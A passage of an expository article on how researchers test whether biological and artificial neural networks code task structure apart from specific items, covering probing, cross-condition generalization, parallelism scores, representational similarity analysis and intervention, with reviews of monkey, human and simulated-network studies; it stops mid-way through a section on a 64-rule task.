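# Testing whether neural networks represent the structure of a task separately from its particular contents

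## What the tests ask and how they work

A neural network is a set of simple connected units that turns inputs into outputs. The units can be neurons in a brain or numbers in a computer program. For each input, every unit has some level of activity, and these levels form a list of numbers that can be treated as a point in a space with one axis per unit. Neuroscientists and AI researchers compare these points across many inputs to work out what a network has learned. Among other things, they want to know whether a network that does well on a task has learned the task's general structure or has learned each case separately.

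*Neural representation of abstract task structure during generalization*, a brain-imaging study of people, gives the example of riding a bicycle and driving a car. The movements have little in common, but rules about when to brake carry over. One driver may have a single rule, to slow down at a red light, plus separate knowledge of levers and pedals, while another may have unrelated habits for red lights on a bicycle and in a car. On familiar roads, both drivers would appear to behave the same way.

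The task structure, here the rule about braking, is the part of a task that stays the same when its particular items change. An entity is an item that fills a place in the structure, such as the bicycle or the car. In experiments, an entity may be an image, object, word or name, and researchers who work with images or made-up words usually call it a stimulus. A network has a factorised code when structure and entity contribute separate components that are added together, so that either can change while the other stays fixed. It has a conjunctive code when each combination of structure and entity has its own pattern, which shares nothing with the others.

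Good performance on new combinations does not show which code a network has. In the imaging study, volunteers learned what different categories of picture were worth in different scenes, and the scenes fell into hidden groups with the same values. The volunteers then judged combinations they had never seen, with no feedback, and were right about 96% of the time from the first trial. But they could in principle have reached the same answers through a chain of associations between conjunctive memories. The researchers therefore had to use reaction times to compare the two explanations. In the second session, a model that grouped scenes under hidden states fit best for 12 of 16 people, and a purely conjunctive model fit best for none. Recordings of internal activity offer more direct evidence, if researchers know what to look for.

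### One task and three codes

Let A be the bicycle, B the car, context 1 a clear road and context 2 a red light. That gives four conditions: A1, A2, B1 and B2. The right response depends only on the context, so context is the structure and the vehicle is the entity.

A factorised code needs two axes, one for the stimulus and one for the context:

A1 = (0, 0), A2 = (0, 1), B1 = (1, 0), B2 = (1, 1)

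The four points are the corners of a square. Going from a clear road to a red light moves the activity one step up for either vehicle.

A conjunctive code gives each condition its own axis:

A1 = (1, 0, 0, 0), A2 = (0, 1, 0, 0), B1 = (0, 0, 1, 0), B2 = (0, 0, 0, 1)

An inverted code is the factorised code with B1 and B2 swapped, so B1 = (1, 1) and B2 = (1, 0). A red light then moves the activity up for the bicycle and down for the car.

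### Presence, form and use

Researchers who write that a network "represents" context may mean any of three things. The first is that an observer could work out the context from the network's activity. The second is that the information is in a form that transfers, so that a method of reading it from bicycle trials also works on car trials. The third is that the network uses the information, so that its response would change if the part of its activity carrying the context changed.

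A group of philosophers and neuroscientists, Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2024), in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, draw similar lines with the mathematics of information. They write s for the feature of interest, n for other features and r for the neural response. Sensitivity is I(s; r) / H(s), where H(s) is the uncertainty about the feature and I(s; r) is the amount by which knowing the response reduces it. Invariance is 1 − I(n; r | s) / H(r | s): once the feature is fixed, how little of the remaining variation in the response the other features explain. Functionality, their word for use, is a causal notion, and they hold that no measure of information is enough to establish it. (They add specificity, the share of the response's variation that the feature accounts for.)

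Sensitivity corresponds to presence, and functionality to use. Invariance comes close to transfer, but the small example shows that the two differ. Each of the three codes gives the four conditions four different points, so the activity completely determines the context and sensitivity is 1. Invariance for the activity as a whole is 0 in all three, because within a given context the vehicle explains all the remaining variation. These measures therefore do not distinguish the square from the conjunctive code. The square differs from the conjunctive code in having a component, the second coordinate, that reflects context and does not vary with the vehicle. Finding such a component requires measures of geometry.

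### The dispute over "explicit"

Writers most often confuse the presence, form and use of information when they call it "explicit". In *Interpreting encoding and decoding models*, the neuroscientists Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2019) call information explicit when downstream neurons could read it out directly, and they treat the success of a linear decoder as the sign of this. A linear decoder is a classifier that compares a weighted sum of activities with a threshold. Because a biological neuron computes roughly a weighted sum of its inputs, a single neuron with the right connections could extract whatever a linear decoder can.

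In the philosophical critique *Decoding the Brain*, Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017) object to inferring that the brain represents something because we can decode it, an inference they call the decoder's dictum. They argue that linear classifiers will use any difference between conditions, including differences the brain itself does not use. In one of their examples, a classifier decoded visual motion from brain scans with 86% accuracy in V1, the first visual area of the cortex, but only 65% in V5/MT+, the area that specialises in motion. Treating accuracy as a guide to representation would therefore wrongly locate motion in V1.

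Philosophers of AI have extended the argument to language models. Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes that a pattern of activity represents a property only if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information to perform its task, and the pattern could in principle misrepresent the property. *Representation in large language models* (2025) replies that tying representation to one task makes the attributions less general and so less explanatory, and that the condition about error is unnecessary. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) objects that decoding relies on the activity's correlation with the world rather than its role inside the system, though interventions sometimes address this. The debate predates these models. *Explicitness with psychological ground* (1998) contrasts a "structural"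 view of explicit information with a "process" view, and defends a middle position on which explicitness comes in degrees.

The disagreement is partly about terminology. Kriegeskorte and Douglas hold that activity represents information only if it serves to convey that information to later regions that act on it, so they do not equate readability with use. The substantive question is how far readability is evidence of use. In an artificial network, the units of the next layer usually do compute weighted sums, as the biological argument assumes, but their weights may still be zero along the direction that the decoder found. It is therefore clearer to call a representation explicit when a simple decoder can read the information in the same way whichever entities are present, and to test separately whether the network uses that information.

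### Ordinary decoding

The most common test needs only recordings and labels. The experimenter collects activity vectors from many trials and labels each with its context. A random split puts most trials in a training set and the rest in a test set, with trials from all four conditions in both. A fitting procedure then uses the training set to choose the decoder's weights w and threshold b so that, as far as possible, w · x > b on context-2 trials and w · x < b on context-1 trials, where x is the activity vector. The result is the decoder's accuracy on the test trials, averaged over many random splits. To estimate chance accuracy, the experimenter repeats the procedure with shuffled labels. AI researchers usually call the decoder a probe.

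A decoder with w = (0, 1) and a threshold of 0.5 is right every time on the factorised code, and so is one with w = (−1, 1, −1, 1) and a threshold of 0 on the conjunctive code. Ordinary decoding therefore cannot distinguish the driver with one rule from the driver with two habits. Kriegeskorte and Douglas illustrate the same problem with an imagined decoder that tells one photograph of a cat from one photograph of a dog. It should work even on activity from the retina, which has nothing like a category "cat", because any two images produce different patterns there. Adding more photographs does not help if the same ones appear in training and test, since a decoder with many weights can fit them one by one.

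A decoder's failure is also hard to interpret. In the inverted code, no straight line separates A1 and B1 from A2 and B2 (the "exclusive or" arrangement), and the best line classifies three of the four correctly. The activity still contains all the information, and a nonlinear decoder would find it. As Pohl and colleagues note, a decoder gives only a lower limit on what the activity contains. *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a review of the method in language processing, adds that the score depends on the probe and its training data as well as on the network under study.

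### Decoding across held-out entities

The test is far more informative if the experimenter trains the decoder on bicycle trials only and tests it on car trials only. In the factorised code, the decoder trained on A has w = (0, 1) and a threshold of 0.5. B1 has 0 on that axis and B2 has 1, so the decoder scores 100%. In the conjunctive code, the decoder trained on A has w = (−1, 1, 0, 0). Both car conditions give exactly 0, which is on the boundary, so the decoder is at chance, 50%. In the inverted code, the decoder classifies every red light as a clear road and every clear road as a red light, so it scores 0%.

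A score well below chance means that the two entities share an axis for context but use it in opposite directions, which is different from having nothing in common. Ordinary decoding can still be perfect in this case. Suppose the two red-light conditions of the inverted code have a value of 0.5 on a third axis, so that A2 = (0, 1, 0.5) and B2 = (1, 0, 0.5), and the other two conditions have a value of 0 there. A decoder trained on all four conditions can use the third axis to classify every trial correctly, while one trained on A alone still gets every B trial wrong.

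Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020), in *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, turned this test into a standard measure in a study of monkeys that had to track a hidden context. They call it cross-condition generalization performance, or CCGP:

CCGP = (1/K) Σₖ (accuracy of decoder k on the conditions left out of its training)

The sum runs over K ways of splitting the conditions into a training group and a test group, and two CCGP figures are comparable only if they use the same splits. With only the two splits by vehicle, A to B and B to A, the square has a CCGP of 100%. Bernardi and colleagues average over every way of choosing a given number of conditions from each side, which for four conditions would also include training pairs such as A1 with B2. The two remaining corners lie on the boundary of a decoder trained on that diagonal, so the average for the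 same square drops to 75%.

The choice of baseline also matters. Shuffling the labels destroys all structure, so a conjunctive code would beat that baseline in ordinary decoding. For CCGP, Bernardi and colleagues instead moved each condition's cloud of points to a random place in the space and measured how often such an arrangement gave a high score by chance. The held-out conditions are new only to the decoder. The researchers point out that the monkeys had met every condition many times, and they treat conditions new to the decoder as a stand-in for conditions new to the animal. Testing whether a network can handle an entity it has never encountered requires a different experiment.

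A second measure from the same study is the cosine of the angle between the arrow from context 1 to context 2 for the bicycle, A2 − A1, and the corresponding arrow for the car, B2 − B1. It needs no decoder. The cosine is 1 if the arrows point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. In the factorised code both arrows are (0, 1), so the cosine is 1. The conjunctive arrows, (−1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, −1, 1), have a cosine of 0, and the inverted arrows have a cosine of −1.

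With more conditions there are more arrows. The parallelism score, or PS, averages the cosine over all pairs of them:

vᵢ = (f(cᵢ) − f(c′ᵢ)) / ‖f(cᵢ) − f(c′ᵢ)‖

PS = max over pairings of [ mean of vᵢ · vⱼ over all i < j ]

Here f(c) is the average activity in condition c, and each arrow joins a condition cᵢ on one side of the variable to a partner c′ᵢ on the other. The formula takes the maximum over pairings because the experimenter may not know which conditions belong together. Four conditions allow two pairings, and eight allow 24. In the three codes above, the natural pairing by vehicle gives the maximum.

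Parallel arrows do not guarantee transfer. If both car points of the factorised code move up by two, to B1 = (1, 2) and B2 = (1, 3), the arrows stay parallel and the code stays factorised, since vehicle and context still add. But both car points now lie above 0.5, the threshold of the decoder trained on A, so transfer falls to 50%. Bernardi and colleagues explain that, in general, transfer can fail because the directions for different variables may not be at right angles. They also warn that transfer suffers if the test conditions lie much closer together than the training ones, or if the noise has an awkward shape. A decoder trained on several entities could learn to discount the shift, which is one reason to train on as many as the experiment allows.

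The square supports fewer linear readouts than the conjunctive code. Four conditions divide into two equal groups in three ways: by context, by vehicle, and by the diagonal grouping of A1 with B2 against A2 with B1. Shattering dimensionality, or SD, is the average accuracy of linear decoders over all such divisions. Linear decoders can read all three from the conjunctive code, which has the maximum SD of 1. They fail on the diagonal grouping in the square, so a later stage could not use one weighted sum to follow a rule such as "press left for A1 and B2". A code can still combine maximum SD with transfer between the vehicles. Raising one corner of the square a little, to B2 = (1, 1, 0.5), with the other corners at 0 on the third axis, makes every grouping linearly readable. Transfer stays at 100% in both directions, and the cosine falls only to about 0.89. Factorised and conjunctive codes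 are thus the ends of a range, and a real network may well fall between them.

### Representational similarity analysis

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) uses all the distances between conditions at once. In *Vocabulary Embeddings Organize Linguistic Structure Early in Language Model Training*, Papadimitriou and Prince (2025) computed the distance between a language model's internal vectors for every pair of words and arranged the results in a matrix. They built a second matrix from a hypothesis, for example with 0 for two words that share a part of speech and 1 for two that don't. The result is the correlation between the two matrices, calculated from only the entries below the diagonal because each matrix is symmetric.

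With dₖ for the network's distance on pair k, hₖ for the distance that the hypothesis predicts, and bars for averages, the Pearson version is:

r = Σₖ (dₖ − d̄)(hₖ − h̄) / √[ Σₖ (dₖ − d̄)² · Σₖ (hₖ − h̄)² ]

Four conditions make six pairs: A1–A2, A1–B1, A1–B2, A2–B1, A2–B2 and B1–B2. The context hypothesis predicts a distance of 0 when the context is the same and 1 when it differs, so its entries are 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1. The squared distances in the factorised code are 1, 1, 2, 2, 1, 1. The correlation between the two lists is only 0.5, even though the code fully separates context from vehicle, because the vehicle also contributes to the distances. Papadimitriou and Prince make a similar point about their own figures, which they interpret only by comparing hypotheses or stages of training.

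Stretching the stimulus axis threefold, so that B1 = (3, 0) and B2 = (3, 1), does not change how context is represented. The arrows are still parallel and the decoder from A still scores 100% on B. But the squared distances become 1, 9, 10, 10, 9, 1, and the correlation with the context hypothesis falls to about −0.41. (A rank correlation would fall from 0.5 to 0.) A researcher with only the RSA result would conclude that the network does not organise its activity by context. RSA in effect weights each variable by how much it changes the activity, and a bicycle and a car may well look more different than a red light and a green one. Experiments on trained networks have produced the same kind of distortion.

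| Code | Ordinary decoding of context | Parallelism score | Transfer from A to B | RSA correlation with context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factorised | 100% | 1 | 100% | 0.5 |
| Factorised, stimulus axis stretched | 100% | 1 | 100% | −0.41 |
| Factorised, B points moved up by two | 100% | 1 | 50% | −0.22 |
| Conjunctive | 100% | 0 | 50% | undefined |
| Inverted | 75% at best | −1 | 0% | −1 |

The conjunctive code has no RSA value because all six of its distances are equal, and a correlation is undefined when one variable is constant. The activity still identifies every condition, because the distances are large. Pohl and colleagues take a matrix with no structure as a sign that the activity carries no information about the stimuli, but this holds only if the distances are no larger than the noise.

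Regression can partly fix the stretched case. Squared distances add up across independent axes, so each of the network's squared distances equals 9 times the entry in a matrix for the vehicle plus 1 times the entry in the matrix for context. A regression on both matrices together recovers the contribution of context exactly. This works here because the two matrices cover every feature that affects the activity. If the experimenter has overlooked a feature, the regression can still give a wrong answer.

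### Intervention

The tests described so far only observe activity. A network could carry the factorised code but use some other part of its activity to determine when to brake. Context would then be present and transfer perfectly without affecting behaviour. Correlation with behaviour cannot rule this out, because the unused copy of the information varies together with the copy the network uses. Pohl and colleagues therefore give the most weight to experiments that change the activity directly while keeping the stimulus and the task the same. Their classic example is electrical stimulation of neurons in a monkey's motion area, MT, which shifts the animal's reports towards the direction of motion to which those neurons respond most.

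An experimenter can set any unit in an artificial network to any value. Activation patching uses this to replace part of the network's activity on one input with activity from another. Suppose the network's activity is (0, 0) on A1, the bicycle on a clear road, and (1, 1) on B2, the car at a red light. The experimenter runs the network on A1 again, but replaces the second coordinate with the one from B2. The activity is now (0, 1), the pattern for a bicycle at a red light, and the network should brake if it uses that coordinate. The experimenter must copy only the second coordinate, because copying both would reproduce the pattern for B2, and the network would brake whatever kind of code it had.

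The other common approach is to remove information. Harding's test of use relies on an operation called "ablate", which removes the information that successful probes can read and leaves the rest of the activity unchanged. If performance on the task then drops by more than it does after a control operation, the network was using that information. Removing only this information is hard, because one direction in the activity often carries several kinds of information.

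A successful intervention does not by itself show that the code is factorised. In the conjunctive code, adding the car's arrow from clear road to red light, (0, 0, −1, 1), to A1 gives (1, 0, −1, 1). If a later layer computes the weighted sum with w = (−1, 1, −1, 1), the sum goes from −1 to +1 and the network brakes, even though bicycle and car share no axis. This happens because the later layer treats their two separate directions as equivalent. The altered pattern also contains a negative value, which no real input produces, and a network's response to activity it never normally has may reveal little about how it works. If its units cannot go below zero, the pattern becomes (1, 0, 0, 1), the sum is 0, and the response is undecided.

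## Hidden context in monkeys and simulated networks

Experimenters cannot control the activity of neurons in a monkey's brain as freely as they can set the units of an artificial network, so most evidence from brains comes from recordings. Bernardi and colleagues presented cross-condition generalization performance (CCGP) and the parallelism score (PS) in a recording study of two monkeys. The monkeys had to respond to images according to a context they could not see.

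### A rule that reverses without warning

On each trial, a monkey held down a button and looked at a screen, where one of four familiar fractal patterns appeared for half a second. For two of the patterns, the monkey had to release the button after the pattern disappeared, and for the other two it had to keep holding. Correct responses to two of the four patterns earned a drink. Correct responses to the other two earned nothing, but an error led to a pause and a repeat of the same trial, so the monkeys had a reason to get all four right.

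After 50 to 70 trials, the context switched. The correct response reversed for all four images, and the reward changed for two of them, an arrangement that kept response and reward independent of each other. No signal marked the switch. The only thing that trials in context 1 had in common was that they tended to come before and after other trials in context 1. (On about a tenth of trials a coloured frame did give the context away, but never in the first five trials after a switch, and the researchers left all of these trials out of their analyses.)

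On the first image after a switch, the monkeys followed the old rule and scored well below chance. They were already above chance on their first encounter with each of the other three images, and after the first correct inference they stayed at about 90%. Had they relearned each image separately, they would have made an error on each, so they had evidently learned that the four responses reverse together. As with the volunteers who judged pictures in scenes, their behaviour does not show what neural code produced it. Bernardi and colleagues point out that a large look-up table of possible trial sequences would support the same inferences without any explicit knowledge of context.

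### Eight conditions and 35 groupings

Four images in two contexts make eight conditions, each with its own combination of context, value (rewarded or not) and action (hold or release). There are 70 ways to pick four of the eight conditions, but picking four gives the same split as picking the other four, so there are 35 ways to split the conditions into two equal groups. Bernardi and colleagues call each split a balanced dichotomy. Three of the splits are context, value and action, but many of the rest don't correspond to any variable an experimenter would think of testing. They analysed all 35 in the same way to see which stood out.

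To measure CCGP for context, Bernardi and colleagues trained a decoder on three conditions from each context and tested it on the fourth from each. With four choices for each context, there are 16 such splits, and the score is the average over them. In the bicycle-and-car example, training on diagonal pairs lowered the average for a perfect square to 75%, but this problem disappears with more conditions. Bernardi and colleagues note that if the eight conditions sit at the corners of a cube, transfer is perfect for all 16 splits. Any three corners of one face partly overlap any three of the opposite face when viewed along the context axis, so the widest gap between the two groups always runs along that axis.

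Only four of the 16 splits leave out the same image in both contexts, so that it never appears in training. In the other 12, the decoder is trained on each test image in the opposite context, which if anything biases it towards the wrong answer.

The parallelism score is computed from four arrows that run from one context to the other. The arrows could join the two appearances of each image, or the conditions that share a value and an action. These pairings are never the same, because the correct action for every image reverses between contexts, so searching all 24 pairings matters here. Keeping the highest-scoring pairing also raises the score of meaningless data, so Bernardi and colleagues run the same search on shuffled data to find the chance level.

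To build the random geometries that serve as the baseline for CCGP, the researchers draw eight new centres from a Gaussian distribution that is the same in every direction, and rescale them so that the conditions differ as much overall as in the recordings. They also permute the neuron labels separately for each condition's cloud of trials, which rotates the cloud but keeps its shape. Context can usually be decoded from such an arrangement, but transfer accuracy averages 50%. The researchers call a variable "abstract" if its CCGP is significantly above this baseline, and such a variable is explicit in the sense used here.

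With 35 dichotomies and a chance band of two standard deviations, one or two could fall outside the band by chance. This matters less for context, value and action, because the researchers had registered their interest in those three beforehand.

### Context before and after the image

The researchers began recording after the monkeys had mastered the task. They recorded 1,378 neurons: 629 in the hippocampus, a structure central to memory; 414 in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex; and 335 in the anterior cingulate cortex. The last two are frontal areas where earlier studies had found neurons that encode rules. The electrodes picked up only a few neurons at a time, so the researchers assembled each population pattern by choosing a random trial of the same condition for each neuron. Patterns built this way do not preserve trial-to-trial correlations between neurons.

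The analysis used two 900-millisecond windows. The first ended 100 milliseconds after the image appeared, too early for the image to affect these areas, and used the conditions of the previous trial. The second began at that point and used the conditions of the current trial. The table lists the shattering dimensionality (SD) and whether each variable was abstract.

| Area | Window | SD | Context | Value | Action |
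|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hippocampus | before image | 0.70 | yes | yes | no |
| Dorsolateral prefrontal | before image | 0.75 | yes | yes | yes |
| Anterior cingulate | before image | 0.74 | yes | yes | yes |
| Hippocampus | after image | 0.88 | yes | yes | yes |
| Dorsolateral prefrontal | after image | 0.89 | no | yes | yes |
| Anterior cingulate | after image | 0.88 | weakly | yes | yes |

Linear decoders could read most of the 35 dichotomies before the image appeared and nearly all of them afterward, but very few were abstract. Decoding accuracy alone would not have identified the abstract ones. In the clearest contrast, a decoder could read context with an accuracy of about 0.9 both from the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex after the image appeared and from the anterior cingulate cortex before the image appeared. CCGP was at chance in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex but about 0.8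 in the anterior cingulate cortex.

Bernardi and colleagues suggest that making the decision causes context to lose its common direction just when the monkey needs it. The right response depends on the combination of image and context, and when a neural population combines them nonlinearly, the direction that represents context is no longer the same for every image. They could not test this explanation because the decision formed too quickly for them to measure CCGP while it was under way.

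For the period before the image, the researchers also compared the average distance between conditions in different contexts with the average distance within a context. By that measure, context seemed to be abstract only in the hippocampus. In the two frontal areas, other variables also had large effects on the activity, so the conditions did not cluster by context even though the context direction was shared. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) gave a similarly misleading result when the vehicle axis was stretched.

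To look for a link with behaviour, the researchers trained decoders on correct trials, using activity from before the image appeared, and tested them on held-out correct trials and on error trials. CCGP for context was lower on error trials by 0.107 in the hippocampus, 0.069 in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and 0.065 in the anterior cingulate cortex, and all three drops were statistically significant. Ordinary decoding of context did not drop significantly in any of the three areas. The researchers take this as a sign that the geometry in particular matters for performance.

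The figures only weakly support that interpretation. Ordinary decoding fell by 0.069, 0.063 and 0.053 in the same three areas. In the two frontal areas, this fall was nearly as large as the fall in CCGP, but its uncertainty was about three times as large. Context did transfer less well on error trials, but it is much less certain that the amount of information about context stayed the same while its form changed.

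### Why transfer and flexibility can coexist

The high SD values mean that none of the three areas had a perfectly factorised code. If the eight conditions sat exactly at the corners of a box, with one axis each for context, value and action, a linear decoder could separate only seven of the 35 dichotomies without error. These are the three named dichotomies and four that group a corner with its three neighbours. The researchers simulated 100 such boxes for each area and window, choosing side lengths that reproduced the observed CCGP. The measured SD was higher than that of every simulated box.

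The square with one raised corner had both high SD and good transfer, although high SD usually comes with poorer transfer. Transfer requires the large differences between conditions to run along shared directions. Reading an arbitrary grouping requires only that each condition also departs slightly from the box in its own direction, by more than the noise. Bernardi and colleagues simulated this with a cube in 100-dimensional space, pushing each corner in a random direction by a varying distance. With little noise, SD and CCGP could both be close to 1. In so many dimensions, a random push is almost at right angles to the cube's axes, so it makes new groupings readable while hardly moving a point towards the context boundary. With five times as much noise, the pushes had to be much larger to make new groupings readable, and SD then rose only as CCGP fell.

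The geometry depended on the population rather than on a few specialised cells. Most neurons responded to mixtures of context, value and action. Removing the most specialised neurons from the analysis lowered CCGP about as much as removing neurons with large decoder weights, whether specialised or not.

### Simulated networks

Bernardi and colleagues tested the measures in a simulation, where they could choose which variables mattered. They trained a small network, with two hidden layers of 100 units, on images of handwritten digits from 1 to 8. The network had to report whether each digit was odd or even and whether it was above 4. Eight digits again give 35 balanced dichotomies, and neither of the trained ones follows from how the digits look, since a 1 does not look especially like a 3. After training, a decoder could read every dichotomy from the second hidden layer almost perfectly,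 and SD was 0.96. Only parity and magnitude had a CCGP and a PS significantly above chance. CCGP and PS thus identified the two variables the network had learned to report, which ordinary decoding could not have done.

The digit network received the right answers for parity and magnitude during training, but nobody told the monkeys the context. Another simulation, in which context was neither an input nor an output of the network, came closer to the monkeys' situation. It used deep Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning in which a network learns to estimate how much reward each action will bring. At the first step of an episode, the network received the image, action and outcome of the previous trial and had to choose "wait". At the next step, it also received the current image and had to choose "hold" or "release".

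The researchers trained 100 of these networks from different random starting points, and the results varied a good deal. In a considerable fraction of them, context, value and action were all abstract in the last hidden layer before the image arrived, as in the monkeys' frontal areas. A network can thus form an abstract code for an unlabeled hidden variable, but these networks did not learn from reward alone. A second training objective made the last hidden layer keep its inputs in a linearly readable form, which may have shaped the geometry. The simulation is also weak evidence about how monkeys acquire their code, because the network never had to retain the context over many trials. The previous image, action and outcome are usually enough to infer it.

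Bernardi and colleagues trained another set of networks directly on the correct responses and outcomes. They found that the code for value became more abstract as context switches became more frequent, and that networks with a more abstract code for value tended to have a less abstract code for context. The geometry therefore depends on how often the rule changes as well as on the rule itself.

### People who infer and people who do not

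Because the monkeys were already experts, their recordings could not show how an abstract code for context arises. Courellis and colleagues (2024) studied this in neurosurgical patients in *Abstract representations emerge in human hippocampal neurons during inference*. *The shape of our thoughts*, the team's own account of the work, describes recordings of more than 3,000 neurons in six brain areas of 17 people, who had electrodes in their brains so that doctors could monitor epileptic seizures. The task closely resembled the monkeys'. The required response to each image (left or right) and the reward (5 or 25 cents) depended on a context that the patients could not observe.

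Patients learned at their own pace, so the researchers could compare sessions where a patient made correct inferences after a switch with sessions where the patient did not. When patients could infer, neurons in the hippocampus represented the context, with CCGP above chance. This held whether patients had worked out the associations themselves or been told them verbally. An abstract code for context therefore does not require long training, or even trial and error. The sessions may have differed in other ways, however, since someone who understands a task may also pay more attention to it.

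The team did not find these effects in the other areas they recorded, whereas in the monkeys the frontal areas also had an abstract code for context before the image appeared. The monkeys' extensive training may explain the difference, as may the choice of frontal areas, since the patients' electrodes were in the medial frontal cortex. That area does represent context in other tasks. Courellis (2025), in a doctoral dissertation, reports that the state of context neurons in the medial frontal cortex just after an instruction predicts how much switching tasks will impair the patient's performance.

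### New colours for an old rule

The subjects in these experiments were already familiar with all the conditions when the decoders were tested on them. Wójcik, Stroud and colleagues (2026), in *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex*, introduced new stimuli and tracked the neural code while two macaques learned them. The animals saw a colour and then a shape, and only had to keep their eyes on the screen. Blue followed by a square, or green followed by a diamond, led to a reward, while the other two combinations did not, so neither colour nor shape predicted reward by itself. Looking away ended the trial, and the animals did this increasingly often when no reward was coming, which showed that they were learning.

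The researchers then added a second pair of colours, pink and khaki, and mixed them in with the old pair. One new colour had the same shape rule as blue, and the other had the same rule as green. The colour set the context, while the shapes stayed the same. To measure transfer, they trained a decoder to tell the two contexts apart with one pair of colours and tested it with the other.

Ordinary decoding of context was as good at the start as at the end, while transfer between the colour pairs rose over the sessions until it matched ordinary decoding. Individual neurons changed in the same way. Early on, a neuron's preference between the contexts in the old colours did not significantly predict its preference in the new ones (a correlation of −0.15), but by the last stage the correlation was 0.37. The information was therefore present from the beginning, but its form changed with learning.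 The researchers took these measurements before the shape appeared, when the animals could not yet know whether a reward was coming. Expectation of reward and preparation to move therefore cannot explain the transfer, though they might have done so in the part of the experiment with only one colour pair.

In their first three sessions with the new colours, the animals were already better at abandoning unrewarded trials than they had been in their first three sessions with the old ones. This was well before the context codes had lined up. The early benefit may instead have come from the code for the colour–shape combination, which predicts the reward and transferred between the colour pairs from the first stage.

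SD fell as Wójcik and colleagues' animals learned, but it was high in Bernardi and colleagues' fully trained monkeys. Wójcik and colleagues attribute such differences to training. Their animals faced one fixed task in which some features, such as the width of the shapes, never mattered, while tasks that come in alternating blocks may encourage the brain to keep temporarily irrelevant information. Wójcik and colleagues also moved the electrodes before every session, so they compared successive samples of neurons and could not track how a single cell's preferences shifted.

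### The same objects in two arrangements

Context in these tasks has only two values. Baram, Nili and colleagues (2026), in *An abstract relational map emerges in the human medial prefrontal cortex*, looked for a code for a whole set of relations. Volunteers learned two graphs, or networks of associations, between the same 17 objects, each marked by a background colour. The graphs had the same shape, but the objects were in different places, and the distance between two objects on one graph did not predict their distance on the other.

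The researchers used functional MRI, which measures activity through changes in blood flow, and relied on repetition suppression, in which a region responds less to an item if it has just responded to one it codes similarly. Suppose a bed appears on the red graph, followed by a ring on the blue graph. A region that codes position in the shared structure should respond less if the ring's position on the blue graph is close to the bed's position on the red one, however far apart the ring and bed are on either graph. Because both graphs use the same objects, a code for the objects would not produce this pattern.

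Responses in the medial prefrontal cortex varied with this cross-graph distance, and the effect appeared in the second of two scanning sessions, held between a day and a week after the first. RSA of the same region in the 22 people with both scans supported the same conclusion. The two results are not fully independent, because the researchers had chosen the region for RSA by its increase in repetition suppression between the same two sessions. Baram and colleagues attribute the change to consolidation, the slow reorganisation of memories after learning. But the volunteers had also practised in the first scan and were more accurate in the second, so the design does not separate the effect of time from that of practice. It also had no third graph to test whether people with a stronger map learn a new arrangement faster.

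### Transfer below chance

Real recordings can also give transfer scores below 50%, as the inverted code does. In the monkeys' hippocampus, a decoder could read the previous action before the next image appeared, but Bernardi and colleagues report that the CCGP for that action was below chance. When they plotted the eight conditions, the "hold" and "release" points lay along two crossing diagonals, close to the exclusive-or arrangement of the inverted code.

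*Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position* (Chericoni, Diao and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger reversal. The researchers recorded 726 hippocampal neurons in 21 epilepsy patients, who used a joystick to chase moving prey across a screen. On many trials there were two prey, and the patient could pursue either. The researchers trained a decoder to tell from neural activity whether the patient's avatar was on the left or the right of the screen, then tested it on the positions of the prey. It was right 73% of the time for the prey that the patient went on to catch and 32% of the time for the other. A decoder trained on the chosen prey was right only 26% of the time for the unchosen one. The researchers conclude that the hippocampus holds a reversed map of the unchosen prey's position.

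The transfer test by Chericoni and colleagues does not rule out a simpler explanation. They computed the patterns for the avatar and for each prey from the same recordings, sorting the activity by a different position each time. These positions are correlated because patients steer towards the prey they are chasing. If the unchosen prey tended to be on the opposite side of the screen from the avatar, a neuron that responds only to the avatar being on the left would fire more when the unchosen prey was on the right. The decoder would then score below chance even if no neuron coded the unchosen prey. The researchers used a model that separates the correlated positions when they examined single neurons, but the transfer test used plain average firing rates.

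Their baseline is also less demanding than the one for the monkeys. They shuffled the left and right labels, which shows that scores of 73% and 32% are not sampling noise, but not how often two unrelated codes would line up, or line up in reverse, by chance. The random geometries used for the monkeys do test this. With a single left–right distinction, a chance alignment also cannot be averaged out over many splits.

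### What recordings leave open

A transfer score that survives every control shows only that information is present in a form that a later area could use for all the images. Bernardi and colleagues found such a code for context in three areas just before the image appeared, but their data do not show which of the three, if any, the monkey's decision depends on. The monkey could infer the context elsewhere and these areas could simply receive the result. It could also work from the look-up table of trial sequences, in which case the context code would be a by-product. The lower CCGP on error trials is consistent with a code that guides behaviour, but equally with a lapse of attention that disturbs both the code and the response.

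Mishchanchuk, Gregoriou and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden state inference requires abstract contextual representations in ventral hippocampus*, found that mice need the ventral hippocampus to infer a hidden state when choosing between two options whose payoffs change, and that neurons there distinguish the two contexts. This is some evidence that the inference requires the neural code for context. However, a brain area does many things at once, so showing that the area is necessary does not establish that the inference depends on the particular direction a decoder finds.

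A more direct test would change the activity along that direction alone. An experimenter could find the context direction from three of the images, shift a monkey's activity along it just before the fourth appears, and see whether the animal follows the other context's rule. The recording studies of monkeys and people described here did not include this intervention.

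## Networks trained to combine many rules

In most of the tasks described so far, context had only two values, so the decoders had few combinations to transfer across. In *Compositional generalization through abstract representations in human and artificial neural networks*, Ito, Klinger and colleagues (2022) used a task with 64 combinations of rules. They gave it to people in a brain scanner and to artificial networks, whose earlier training they could control.

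### Twelve rules and 64 combinations

Each combination has a logic rule, a sensory rule and a motor rule. For example, if the rules are "both", "red" and "left middle", the volunteer gets two stimuli in a row and presses a button with the left middle finger if both were red, or with the left index finger if not. The other logic rules are "either", "neither" and "not both". The sensory and motor rules also number four each, which makes 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 combinations. Each stimulus is a coloured bar with a tone, and a pair of stimuli can take 256 forms.

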